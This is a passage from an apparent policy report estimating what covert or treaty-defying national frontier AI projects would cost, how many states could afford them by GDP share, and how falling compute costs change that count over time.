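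| What the price covers | Per H100-equivalent | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only, 2024–25 smuggling cases | $15,000–23,000 | $150–230 million | $1.5–2.3 billion |
| Whole site, open-market prices | $31,000 | $310 million | $3.1 billion |
| Whole site, restricted-chip prices of 2026 | $51,000–74,000 | $510–740 million | $5.1–7.4 billion |
| Whole site, Huawei chips | $79,000 | $790 million | $7.9 billion |

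At restricted prices, and with the cost spread over four years, the smaller site would cost the state $130–185 million a year and the larger one $1.3–1.9 billion, before salaries and electricity. Hiding a building must add something, but there is no good evidence on how much, so these figures leave it out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates that the hardware for an illicit model at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million.

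At 35% of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take a little over three days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, and about two months to match GPT-4's training run. The larger site would need four to five months for a run the size of Grok 3's, if it did nothing else. It would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, and developers use most of their computing power for experiments. A hidden project could therefore match the frontier models of 2023 and perhaps those of early 2025, but it could hardly keep up with the leading developers of 2026.

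### Penalties

A state that openly defies other countries can run a larger project than one that works in secret, but it risks penalties such as sanctions. Iran's nuclear program is the best-known case in which the penalties cost far more than the project probably did. In April 2015, US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012. That is about $50 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of Iran's GDP. If Iran had spent the same share of GDP on its nuclear program as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would have spent about $2 billion a year.

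Lew was defending a policy and had a reason to give a high number. But his figure is plausible, since Iran's exports had fallen by more than a million barrels a day when oil mostly sold for around $100 a barrel. The true loss was somewhat smaller than the lost revenue, because Iran still had the unsold oil in the ground.

However, the $50 billion a year was lost income, not money the government had to find in its budget, so adding it to the price of the Iranian program would be misleading. A program costing 0.4% of GDP would have taken only about 0.44% of an economy that was a tenth smaller, so even heavy sanctions left Iran able to pay. The sanctions had more effect on its willingness to pay. Iran went on enriching uranium while the losses mounted, but in July 2015 it agreed to limit the program in return for sanctions relief.

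Sanctions would do more damage to a state's ability to pay for AI than for nuclear weapons, because chips have to be bought with foreign currency. Sanctions cost Iran about $50 billion a year in export revenue, about twice what today's cheapest plausible frontier project would cost. A state that trades little has less to lose. North Korea exported less than $3 billion worth of goods in 2015.

Besides imposing sanctions, governments can attack facilities, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, so one successful attack could destroy a facility worth more than a year's budget for a $25 billion project. The state might also be unable to replace the chips at any price.

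A covert project carries some of this cost too, because someone may expose it. Suppose exposure would cost a trading country $10 billion a year and its government puts the chance of exposure at one in five. The expected loss would be $2 billion a year, more than the yearly cost of even the larger hidden site. For a country like that, the risk of penalties might matter more than the price of the chips.

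### Staff, electricity and time

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI. Leicht's plan for a coalition project calls for about 3,150 researchers and technical staff. If there are 10,000 to 30,000 such people, the project would have to employ about a tenth to a third of them.

Very high pay would attract some researchers, but under an international ban they would be taking on prohibited work. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort worldwide would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. A defiant state could protect its own citizens from prosecution, but foreign recruits might never be able to go home. The people running a covert project would also have to trust everyone they hired. Scher suggests rewarding people who report secret projects,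 as an American financial regulator does for tips in its own field. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

AI may ease the shortage of researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A state with capable models could run copies of them instead of recruiting people, but running many copies takes computing power, so it would need more chips. It might also lose access to the best foreign models if their owners enforced the ban.

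Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data center, but a state can't always get enough of it. A budget of $25 billion a year can sustain 2.9 gigawatts of equipment. Running constantly, that equipment would use about 25 terawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling, which is about as much electricity as North Korea generates in total, according to South Korean estimates. Richer countries have more electricity, but they may still need years to build plants and transmission lines. A 10-megawatt site doesn't have this problem, so electricity limits a large defiant project much more than a small covert one.

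All these shortages cause delays, which matter more for a frontier AI project than they did for Pakistan's bomb. A project that falls two years behind may not be able to catch up by spending more later, because the leaders are raising their own spending two- to fourfold each year. A late project could still catch up, though, if an agreement had halted progress at the frontier.

### How far substitutes go

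Determined governments have often found ways around controls. Pakistan built its centrifuges with imported parts that the suppliers' governments didn't want it to have. Chinese buyers have likewise obtained restricted chips, and by the end of 2025 the smuggled total was about as large as the entire stock of xAI, then a leading American developer. China's own chips are also improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are starting to train them.

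Research can also replace some hardware. Scher cites a study in which Peter Barnett found that about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. A state could do that kind of work almost anywhere. But researchers at the large companies report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a project with few chips would have trouble telling which ideas would work at that scale.

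The substitutes also cost more and are available in smaller quantities. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they have to. Pakistan could also choose among several manufacturers for many of its centrifuge parts, which a buyer of the best AI chips can't do.

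Substitution can therefore probably support a project with tens of thousands of chips, or several hundred thousand in China's case, but there is no sign yet that it can support one with millions. Nearly all the evidence comes from China, where smugglers had an enormous market and developers could turn to a domestic chipmaker when supplies ran short. A middle-sized country under an international ban would have neither a market that large nor a chipmaker of its own.

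## Counting the states that could pay

The size of economy that a state needs depends on what the project costs each year and how much of its GDP the government will give up:

GDP needed = yearly cost ÷ share of GDP the state will spend

To fund a project costing $5 billion a year, a state needs a GDP of $500 billion if it will spend 1% of GDP, or $1.25 trillion if it will spend only 0.4%. The table repeats this calculation for the four yearly budgets that existing AI projects suggest, using the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) estimates of market-rate GDP for 2026. Each cell gives the number of states with a large enough economy, then the GDP required.

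| Yearly cost | At 0.4% of GDP | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 69 ($125 billion) | 98 ($50 billion) | 126 ($25 billion) |
| $5 billion | 19 ($1.25 trillion) | 37 ($500 billion) | 54 ($250 billion) |
| $25 billion | 2 ($6.25 trillion) | 10 ($2.5 trillion) | 19 ($1.25 trillion) |
| $125 billion | 1 ($31.25 trillion) | 2 ($12.5 trillion) | 2 ($6.25 trillion) |

The count includes Taiwan, which has its own government and budget, and leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Puerto Rico. It also leaves out Cuba, Syria and North Korea because the IMF has no 2026 estimates for them.

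The $25 billion row matters most because $25 billion is the lowest budget that plausibly supports a frontier AI project today. Ten states could pay that much with 1% of GDP: the United States, China, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Russia, Italy and Brazil. If the United States and China made the agreement, the other eight could still afford to break it.

Many states are so close to a line that a small change in exchange rates would move them across it.

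| GDP needed | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| $31.25 trillion | United States ($32.6 trillion) | China ($21.5 trillion) |
| $6.25 or $12.5 trillion | China ($21.5 trillion) | Germany ($5.5 trillion) |
| $2.5 trillion | Italy ($2.70 trillion), Brazil ($2.65 trillion) | Canada ($2.49 trillion), South Korea ($2.25 trillion) |
| $1.25 trillion | Netherlands ($1.42 trillion), Saudi Arabia ($1.34 trillion) | Switzerland ($1.14 trillion), Poland ($1.13 trillion) |
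| $500 billion | Bangladesh ($506 billion), Philippines ($502 billion) | Denmark ($499 billion), South Africa ($489 billion) |
| $250 billion | New Zealand ($273 billion), Hungary ($266 billion) | Iraq ($245 billion), Ukraine ($229 billion) |
| $125 billion | Ghana ($129 billion), Ethiopia ($127 billion) | Venezuela ($124 billion), DR Congo ($122 billion) |
| $50 billion | Latvia ($53 billion), Estonia ($51 billion) | Bahrain ($46 billion), Nepal ($46 billion) |
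| $25 billion | Nicaragua ($25.4 billion), Chad ($25.2 billion) | Mozambique ($24.8 billion), Jamaica ($23.9 billion) |

Under this rule, the Philippines could pay for a $5 billion project at 1% of GDP and Denmark could not. That comparison should not be taken literally, and the counts are better read as rough estimates of how many states could pay than as lists of which ones could.

### Why 0.4%, 1% and 2%

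The lowest share, 0.4%, is what the United States spent in the peak year of the wartime Manhattan Project and roughly what Pakistan has kept spending each year on its arsenal in peacetime. It is therefore a cautious estimate for any state that badly wants frontier AI.

The evidence for higher shares is weaker. North Korea may have spent 1–2% of GDP on nuclear weapons in an expensive year, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about 2% of US GDP. An economy can therefore supply that much, though a secret or banned project could not count on revenue from customers to recover its costs.

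South Korea has the largest government commitment to AI relative to GDP for which there are good figures, at about 0.9% for 2027, and most of it goes to industry. Spending 1% of GDP on a frontier project alone would be more than any government is known to spend on AI now, but it is still plausible for a state that thinks its survival depends on the result.

### What governments spend now

Governments have announced far more money for AI than they have spent. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, tracks 185 government-backed projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. However, the totals combine money planned in roadmaps, money committed in signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them.

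South Korea's plans are the easiest to interpret because they are in a national budget. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will put 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, into semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI" (robots and other machines that use AI). A separate 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, goes to frontier AI, including a national model. Only this second sum, 0.16% of GDP, is clearly for something like a frontier project. The government also plans to supply 10,000 AI chips for the national model, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026), compared with the 3 million that Leicht's coalition would need.

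Japan has committed money to a national AI model and announced a much larger investment plan. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government will give a consortium led by SoftBank up to 1 trillion yen over five years. The first payment is 387 billion yen, about $2.4 billion or 0.06% of GDP, and the rest depends on progress. *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy* (Li, 2026) describes the larger plan, which totals $2.3 trillion through fiscal 2040. That averages more than $150 billion a year over fifteen years, or 3.5% of GDP, which would nominally cover the most expensive AI project in the table. But the total covers several strategic industries and includes private investment, so it doesn't show how much the government itself would spend on AI.

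The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion (about $11.7 billion), roughly half from the EU itself. The tender is also meant to attract at least €20 billion of private money. Even if the whole public contribution were spent in one year, it would be 0.05% of the EU's GDP.

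In France most of the money is private. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, but companies and foreign funds had promised it, and the government can't redirect it to a project of its own. CNAS lists a much smaller public item that has led to a working machine, €25 million for an AI-capable part of the Adastra supercomputer.

In 2024, India's government approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) for a five-year AI program, or around 0.006% of GDP a year. India could spend more than sixty times as much before reaching 0.4%, so we can infer little from its present budget about what it could afford.

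The largest numbers come from the Gulf, where it is hardest to tell who is paying. In May 2025 the UAE broke ground on the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. A consortium led by the Emirati company G42 is building the campus with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) puts the price at $30 billion. At the usual $38 billion per gigawatt, that would not quite pay for one gigawatt, so it presumably covers only the first phase.

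Abu Dhabi's government also has an AI cloud in operation. CNAS lists its budget as $3.54 billion and its hardware as more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At American prices, that many chips and a building to hold them would cost about $0.3 billion. Unless the site has far more chips than that, most of the budget must pay for something else, such as software and services.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity. Building it would cost about $230 billion, or 17% of the country's annual GDP. The company is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah) reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That $2.5 billion would pay for about 65 megawatts.

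| Government | Public money with a budget behind it | Larger announcement |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $3.5 billion for frontier AI and $16 billion for chips, data centers and physical AI, all in 2027 | – |
| Japan | $2.4 billion in fiscal 2026 | $2.3 trillion to 2040, public and private, many industries |
| European Union | Up to $11.7 billion, tender open | At least €20 billion from private investors |
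| France | €25 million for one machine | €109 billion, private |
| India | $1.2 billion over five years | – |
| UAE | $3.5 billion for a government cloud | $30 billion campus, payers mixed |
| Saudi Arabia | – | Over six gigawatts, no full funding |

None of these governments budgets close to 0.4% of GDP for frontier AI, and even South Korea budgets only 0.16%. This doesn't show that they couldn't pay, because they may not want a frontier project enough to fund one, or they may expect to buy access more cheaply from American companies.

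### What GDP leaves out

GDP is a poor measure of how many dollars a government can raise. In Ghana and Ethiopia, 0.4% of GDP would just cover a $0.5 billion project, but Ghana defaulted on foreign debt in 2022 and Ethiopia in 2023, and few lenders would advance either of them money for chips. Richer states can borrow more easily. Leicht compares the coalition project's cost with special debt packages that Germany has taken on before, and Li reports that Japan has relaxed long-standing fiscal limits to pay for its strategy. But borrowing works better for a project with an end date than for one whose cost multiplies every year.

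Foreign currency is a tighter limit for poor states. Hardware is about 80% of the cost, so a $5 billion project would need around $4 billion a year in foreign currency. Bangladesh would have to cut other imports to pay for it. Singapore's GDP is only a third larger, but it earns far more abroad and would find the money much more easily.

Counting sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, would raise the number of states that could pay $25 billion a year from ten to perhaps thirteen. Norway fails the test even at 2% of GDP, because a project costing $25 billion a year would take 3.8%. But its oil fund holds roughly $2 trillion, and the project would take little more than 1% of that each year. Singapore and the UAE are in a similar position.

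Saudi Arabia is a doubtful addition to the list of states that could pay. Its wealth fund is large but may have little cash to spare. Humain, which the fund backs, is looking for outside investors to supply even the first $2.5 billion.

Military spending also competes with AI for money, most of all in states with dangerous neighbors. Pakistan could pay for a $0.5 billion project with 0.1% of its GDP. A $5 billion project would take 1.1%, which is more than three times what its nuclear arsenal costs and about a third of its military budget. Pakistan's generals would have to believe that AI was worth large cuts to their army.

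### A large middle power: South Korea

Ten states could pay $25 billion with 1% of their GDP. South Korea falls just outside this group because it would need 1.1%, but its public finances are stronger than this share suggests. The semiconductor boom has raised tax revenue so much that the government is creating a fund of 162.3 trillion won ($122 billion), almost enough for one year of the most expensive project in the table. Stan reports that the government expects its deficit to fall to 0.1% of GDP in 2027 and its debt to 48.3%. South Korea also earns enough foreign currency, since its exports came to $930 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

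Other groups already have claims on the money. The fund is meant for young people, education and poorer regions as well as industry, and the opposition wanted to pay down debt instead. Before passing the budget on December 2, the National Assembly cut the share of the fund's spending that the government can change without the Assembly's approval from 30% to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The lower limit would make a large secret payment harder. The defense budget for 2027 is $54.7 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026), so a $25 billion project would cost nearly half that much.

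An international limit on AI could also remove the money a country would need to defy it. South Korea's windfall comes largely from selling memory chips to companies building AI data centers. If a treaty stopped most of that building, chip sales and tax revenue would fall. South Korea could probably still pay $25 billion a year by borrowing, but it would be giving up much more than it would today.

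South Korea would also start with little equipment. It had no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June.

### A Gulf state: the UAE

The UAE has a GDP of $661 billion. At 1% of GDP it could spend $6.6 billion a year, which is enough for a $5 billion project but far short of the frontier. A $25 billion project would take 3.8% of GDP, nearly ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Abu Dhabi's state funds, which hold well over $1 trillion, make such a project possible. The ruling family can also direct that money with much less opposition than a parliament would offer.

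The planned campus is still too expensive for the UAE to fund alone. At $38 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion, or 29% of a year's GDP. Outside partners make the plan affordable, but they would probably leave if the UAE defied an international agreement. The campus shows that the UAE can attract foreign money to AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the UAE could pay for a project that defied such an agreement.

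The UAE also has to pay to protect whatever it builds. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the country began revising its plan for a single site after the attacks, and Stan reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace it. There is no public estimate of the extra cost of hardening, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $543 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. They rank the UAE first for speed, at about 22 months from approval to running chips, but a war could easily take that advantage away.

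### North Korea

South Korea's central bank puts North Korea's GDP at $33.8 billion, so 1% is $338 million a year. United Nations figures are about half as large, which would make 1% only $172 million. By the central bank's estimate, North Korea could pay for a $0.5 billion project with 1.5% of GDP, which is within the range it may have spent on nuclear weapons. A $5 billion project would take 15% of GDP and a $25 billion one 74%. No government has spent anything like that share of GDP on a single weapon. North Korea would also need most of the money in dollars.

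GDP leaves out theft, an important source of those dollars. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. If North Korea could spend it all, the money would cover three years of a project costing $0.5 billion a year, but less than four months of one costing $5 billion a year. Theft therefore makes the cheapest project easier for North Korea to afford, but it doesn't bring the country closer to the frontier.

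### A coalition's share

Leicht's $500 billion project would cost the EU, Canada and Australia $125 billion a year. Their combined GDP is $27.4 trillion, so the project would take 0.46% of it annually, slightly more than the 0.4% of GDP the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. In total, the project would cost 1.8% of one year's GDP, nearly twice the Manhattan Project's 1%.

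| Who pays | Combined GDP | Share per year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany alone | $5.5 trillion | 2.3% |
| EU alone | $22.8 trillion | 0.55% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | $27.4 trillion | 0.46% |
| The same with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $38.3 trillion | 0.33% |

If each member paid in proportion to its GDP, Germany's share would be $25 billion a year, which is what the cheapest plausible frontier project costs. Germany could in principle spend that money on its own project, but it would have only a fifth of the coalition's budget and would need years to reach full capacity because it would start with few chips.

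Sharing a model makes economic sense because training it costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries can split the cost of training and then each pay for running the model themselves.

The political obstacles are larger than one would guess from the 0.46% figure. Every EU member must agree to a long-term budget, and Brookings expects legal challenges to any new common borrowing. One year of the coalition project would cost more than ten times all the public money in the gigafactory tender. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members good terms for leaving, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. A coalition could pay at nearly the Manhattan rate only if twenty-nine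 governments kept agreeing to do so for four years.

### How the count moves

The estimate of ten states assumes a cost of $25 billion a year and a share of 1%. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | GDP needed | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 trillion | 10 |
| Share of 0.4% | $6.25 trillion | 2 |
| Share of 2% | $1.25 trillion | 19 |
| Cost doubles to $50 billion | $5 trillion | 3 |
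| Cost halves to $12.5 billion | $1.25 trillion | 19 |
| Restricted-chip prices ($41–60 billion) | $4.1–6 trillion | 5 to 2 |
| World Bank GDP for 2025 | $2.5 trillion | 9 |
| EU acts as one state | $2.5 trillion | 8 |

The result is so sensitive because eight economies lie between $2 trillion and $3 trillion, close to the cutoff. If governments would spend 1.2% of GDP instead of 1%, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Australia and Spain would join, bringing the count to 15. At 0.85%, Russia, Italy and Brazil would drop out, leaving seven. Nobody knows what a government would be willing to spend to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so the estimate for a $25 billion project is roughly seven to fifteen states, before accounting for the extra cost of defying a ban.

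The number of states that could pay for a $125 billion project hardly depends on the share of GDP they are assumed to spend. Any share from 0.6% to 2.2% gives the same two states, the United States and China, because China's economy is four times as large as Germany's, the next largest.

Measuring GDP at PPP would be a more serious mistake than choosing a slightly wrong share of it. Russia's GDP is $7.5 trillion by that measure, so 0.4% of it would appear to cover a $25 billion project. At market exchange rates, 0.4% of Russia's GDP is $11 billion.

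The count depends most on the type of project. Two to five states could pay for a defiant frontier project at restricted-chip prices with 1% of GDP. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $1.3–1.9 billion a year before salaries and electricity, which about 60 states could pay with the same share of GDP. About 140 could pay for a hidden site a tenth of that size. Neither hidden site could keep up with the frontier, but training at either could break a treaty that limits it.

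CNAS reports that a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips in about 73 days. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. The chips for such a violation, and a building to hold them, would cost around $50 million at American prices. Nearly 150 states could pay that with 0.4% of one year's GDP.

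## Whether falling costs let more states in

The number of states that could pay for AI will change quickly, because frontier models are getting more expensive while a fixed level of capability, such as that of today's best models, is getting cheaper.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), hardware improves 1.5-fold each year, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. At those rates, the leaders' spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing cost of repeating the previous year's work falls by a factor of 4.5.

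A state can't reach the frontier by waiting for costs to fall. If the annual cost of the cheapest plausible frontier project rises from $25 billion to $50 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028, the number of states that could fund it with 1% of GDP drops from ten to three and then to two. Waiting helps only a state that would settle for a fixed level of capability.

### What makes a fixed capability cheaper

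Computing power itself gets cheaper fairly slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Berg and Ho assumed the same rate, and the 28% yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues used implies about 1.4. These rates describe open markets. Under tight controls, prices can rise, as they did for old A100 servers in China.

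Better algorithms lower the price faster, but researchers disagree about how much faster. They usually measure the fall in training compute needed to reach a given score, so better training data also counts as "algorithmic progress". The newest estimate, Tadepalli's from October 2026, is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier results, with half the weight on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest goes to three studies of training. One of these, by Ho and colleagues (2024), covered 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

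Other recent estimates range from 1.6-fold, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, to 60-fold, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* give figures in between.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
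|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | – | Gains with data and model size held fixed |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Four earlier estimates, pooled |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 3–40× | Models with the best algorithms of their time |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | A researcher's best guess for all stages of training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | – | Models of 2023–2025 that reached a score with the least compute so far |

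The highest estimates depend on a few comparisons between very different developers. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months later and scored almost the same with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/120 as much. That difference may not all reflect progress in efficiency, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and DeepSeek may have trained on the output of other companies' models. Trend lines fitted to a few such points can give absurd rates, including one of 30,000-fold a year.

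Training on another model's output, loosely called distillation, also makes progress look faster because nobody counts the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A state estimating its own costs is right to leave out the teacher, since someone else has already paid for it.

Some improvements also help large projects more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that retrained older designs to measure how much each change contributed. Most of the gain came from replacing LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the switch to a modern Transformer made training about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The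 experiments were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a state with a small budget will progress more slowly than the headline rates.

A reasonable central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing a project needs to about a third each year, though a half or a tenth wouldn't be surprising. Together with better hardware, that cuts the project's computing cost to about a quarter each year.

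### Copying and automated research

Copying an existing model brings a one-time saving on top of these yearly rates. After Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that training on frontier models' output reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute.

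The saving shrinks if the copy is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress already include some distillation, so an analyst who uses those rates and also applies a full discount for copying would count part of the saving twice.

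Company budgets give a rough check on the cost of a whole project. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and announced its o3 model that December. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent under $0.7 billion on compute in 2025, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent. By this measure, the cost of reaching o3's level fell at least sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The comparison exaggerates the fall because OpenAI's budget also paid for other models. Z.ai could also learn from earlier developers, but a state starting its own project could do the same.

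AI that does research could speed up the decline in costs, although nobody has measured by how much. One sign is that programmers working on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI kept accelerating its own development with no additional chips or people. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, since the simulations cover a wide range of uncertain inputs, and the result depends mostly on the disputed rate of efficiency gains. If such an acceleration happened, any forecast that assumes a constant rate of efficiency gains would underestimate them. The developers with the best models and the most chips would benefit first, but outsiders would benefit too if the methods leaked.

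### How long a state has to wait

Suppose a capability costs *C* today, a state can spend *B* a year, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* / *f*ᵗ. The state can pay once this has fallen to *B*, so the wait is:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*)

If a capability costs $5 billion and a state can spend $0.3 billion a year, a little under 1% of North Korea's GDP, the cost has to fall about 17-fold before one year's spending covers it. That takes about 11 years at *f* = 1.3, roughly the rate from hardware improvements alone. It takes 4.1 years at *f* = 2 and 2.6 years at *f* = 3.

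The wait depends much more on *f* than on the starting price. At *f* = 2, doubling the starting price adds only one year. A chip ban that raises prices therefore delays a state longer when progress is slow. Restricted-chip prices raise the cost of a project by 65–140%, which adds five to ten months to the wait at *f* = 3 but about two to three years at *f* = 1.3.

A frontier project costs $25 billion today. The next table shows how long other states would have to wait to match today's best models if they spent 1% of their present GDP.

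| Cost falls to | States that could pay | *f* = 1.3 | *f* = 2 | *f* = 3 | *f* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | 19 | 2.6 years | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $5 billion | 37 | 6.1 years | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| $2.5 billion | 54 | 8.8 years | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| $0.5 billion | 98 | 14.9 years | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

At *f* = 3, about fifty states could afford by late 2028 to match the best models of late 2026. If the cost of reaching the frontier doubles each year, only the United States and China could still afford to keep up by then. Economic growth would shorten the longer waits somewhat. If budgets grow by 5% a year, the wait in the earlier example falls from 11 years to 9.

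Salaries could make the waits much longer, because they don't fall with the price of computing. Staff and overheads take perhaps a fifth to a third of a project's budget. If a quarter of the $5 billion is fixed, the cost never drops below $1.25 billion, and the state with $0.3 billion can never afford the project. The fixed cost could be lower, because a copier needs fewer researchers than a pioneer, a poor country pays most of its staff less, and AI may take over part of the work. But even if only 5% of the $5 billion is fixed, the wait at *f* = 3 grows from 2.6 years to 4.1.

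Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a state needs. A $25 billion project uses about 3.5 million H100-equivalents today. After a fivefold gain in efficiency, it would need 700,000 to do the same work, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Few states could obtain that many smuggled chips, but those that could would have enough for such a project.

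### When the leaders' advantage protects anyone

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more actors afford a given level of performance (the access effect) but does not necessarily help them catch up. Everyone also gets more from the compute they already have (the performance effect), so the largest investors can reach new capabilities first and keep their lead.

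If a new method triples efficiency for everyone, a developer with a hundred times as much compute as a small state keeps its hundredfold lead. If the method works better at large scale, the lead grows.

Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the danger. It can help in cybersecurity, because the first developer with a capability can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. It may also help in military uses, where relative strength matters. But a model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen would be dangerous even if the leaders had a far better model, unless they had used their lead to prepare vaccines or other defenses. Other countries benefit only if the leaders share what they learn.

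The time available for such preparation is short. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly shorter average lag, around three months, as of October 2025. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI.

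The real gap may be longer, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the gap is almost twice as long on the private ones, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four.

The lag also varies with the type of capability and over time. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If so, an average lag measured late in a cycle would understate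 how far ahead the next breakthrough puts the leader.

A state that uses an open-weight model needs only enough chips to run it, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. Whatever its budget, a state therefore waits out the lag of four to eight months for capabilities that developers release openly, and the formula matters for capabilities that nobody releases.

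### What a ban would change

An effective ban would stop the frontier from advancing, which would end the performance effect. Outsiders would get closer to the best permitted model every year, which they don't do now. The leaders would keep some protection, since they could still use their existing models for defense.

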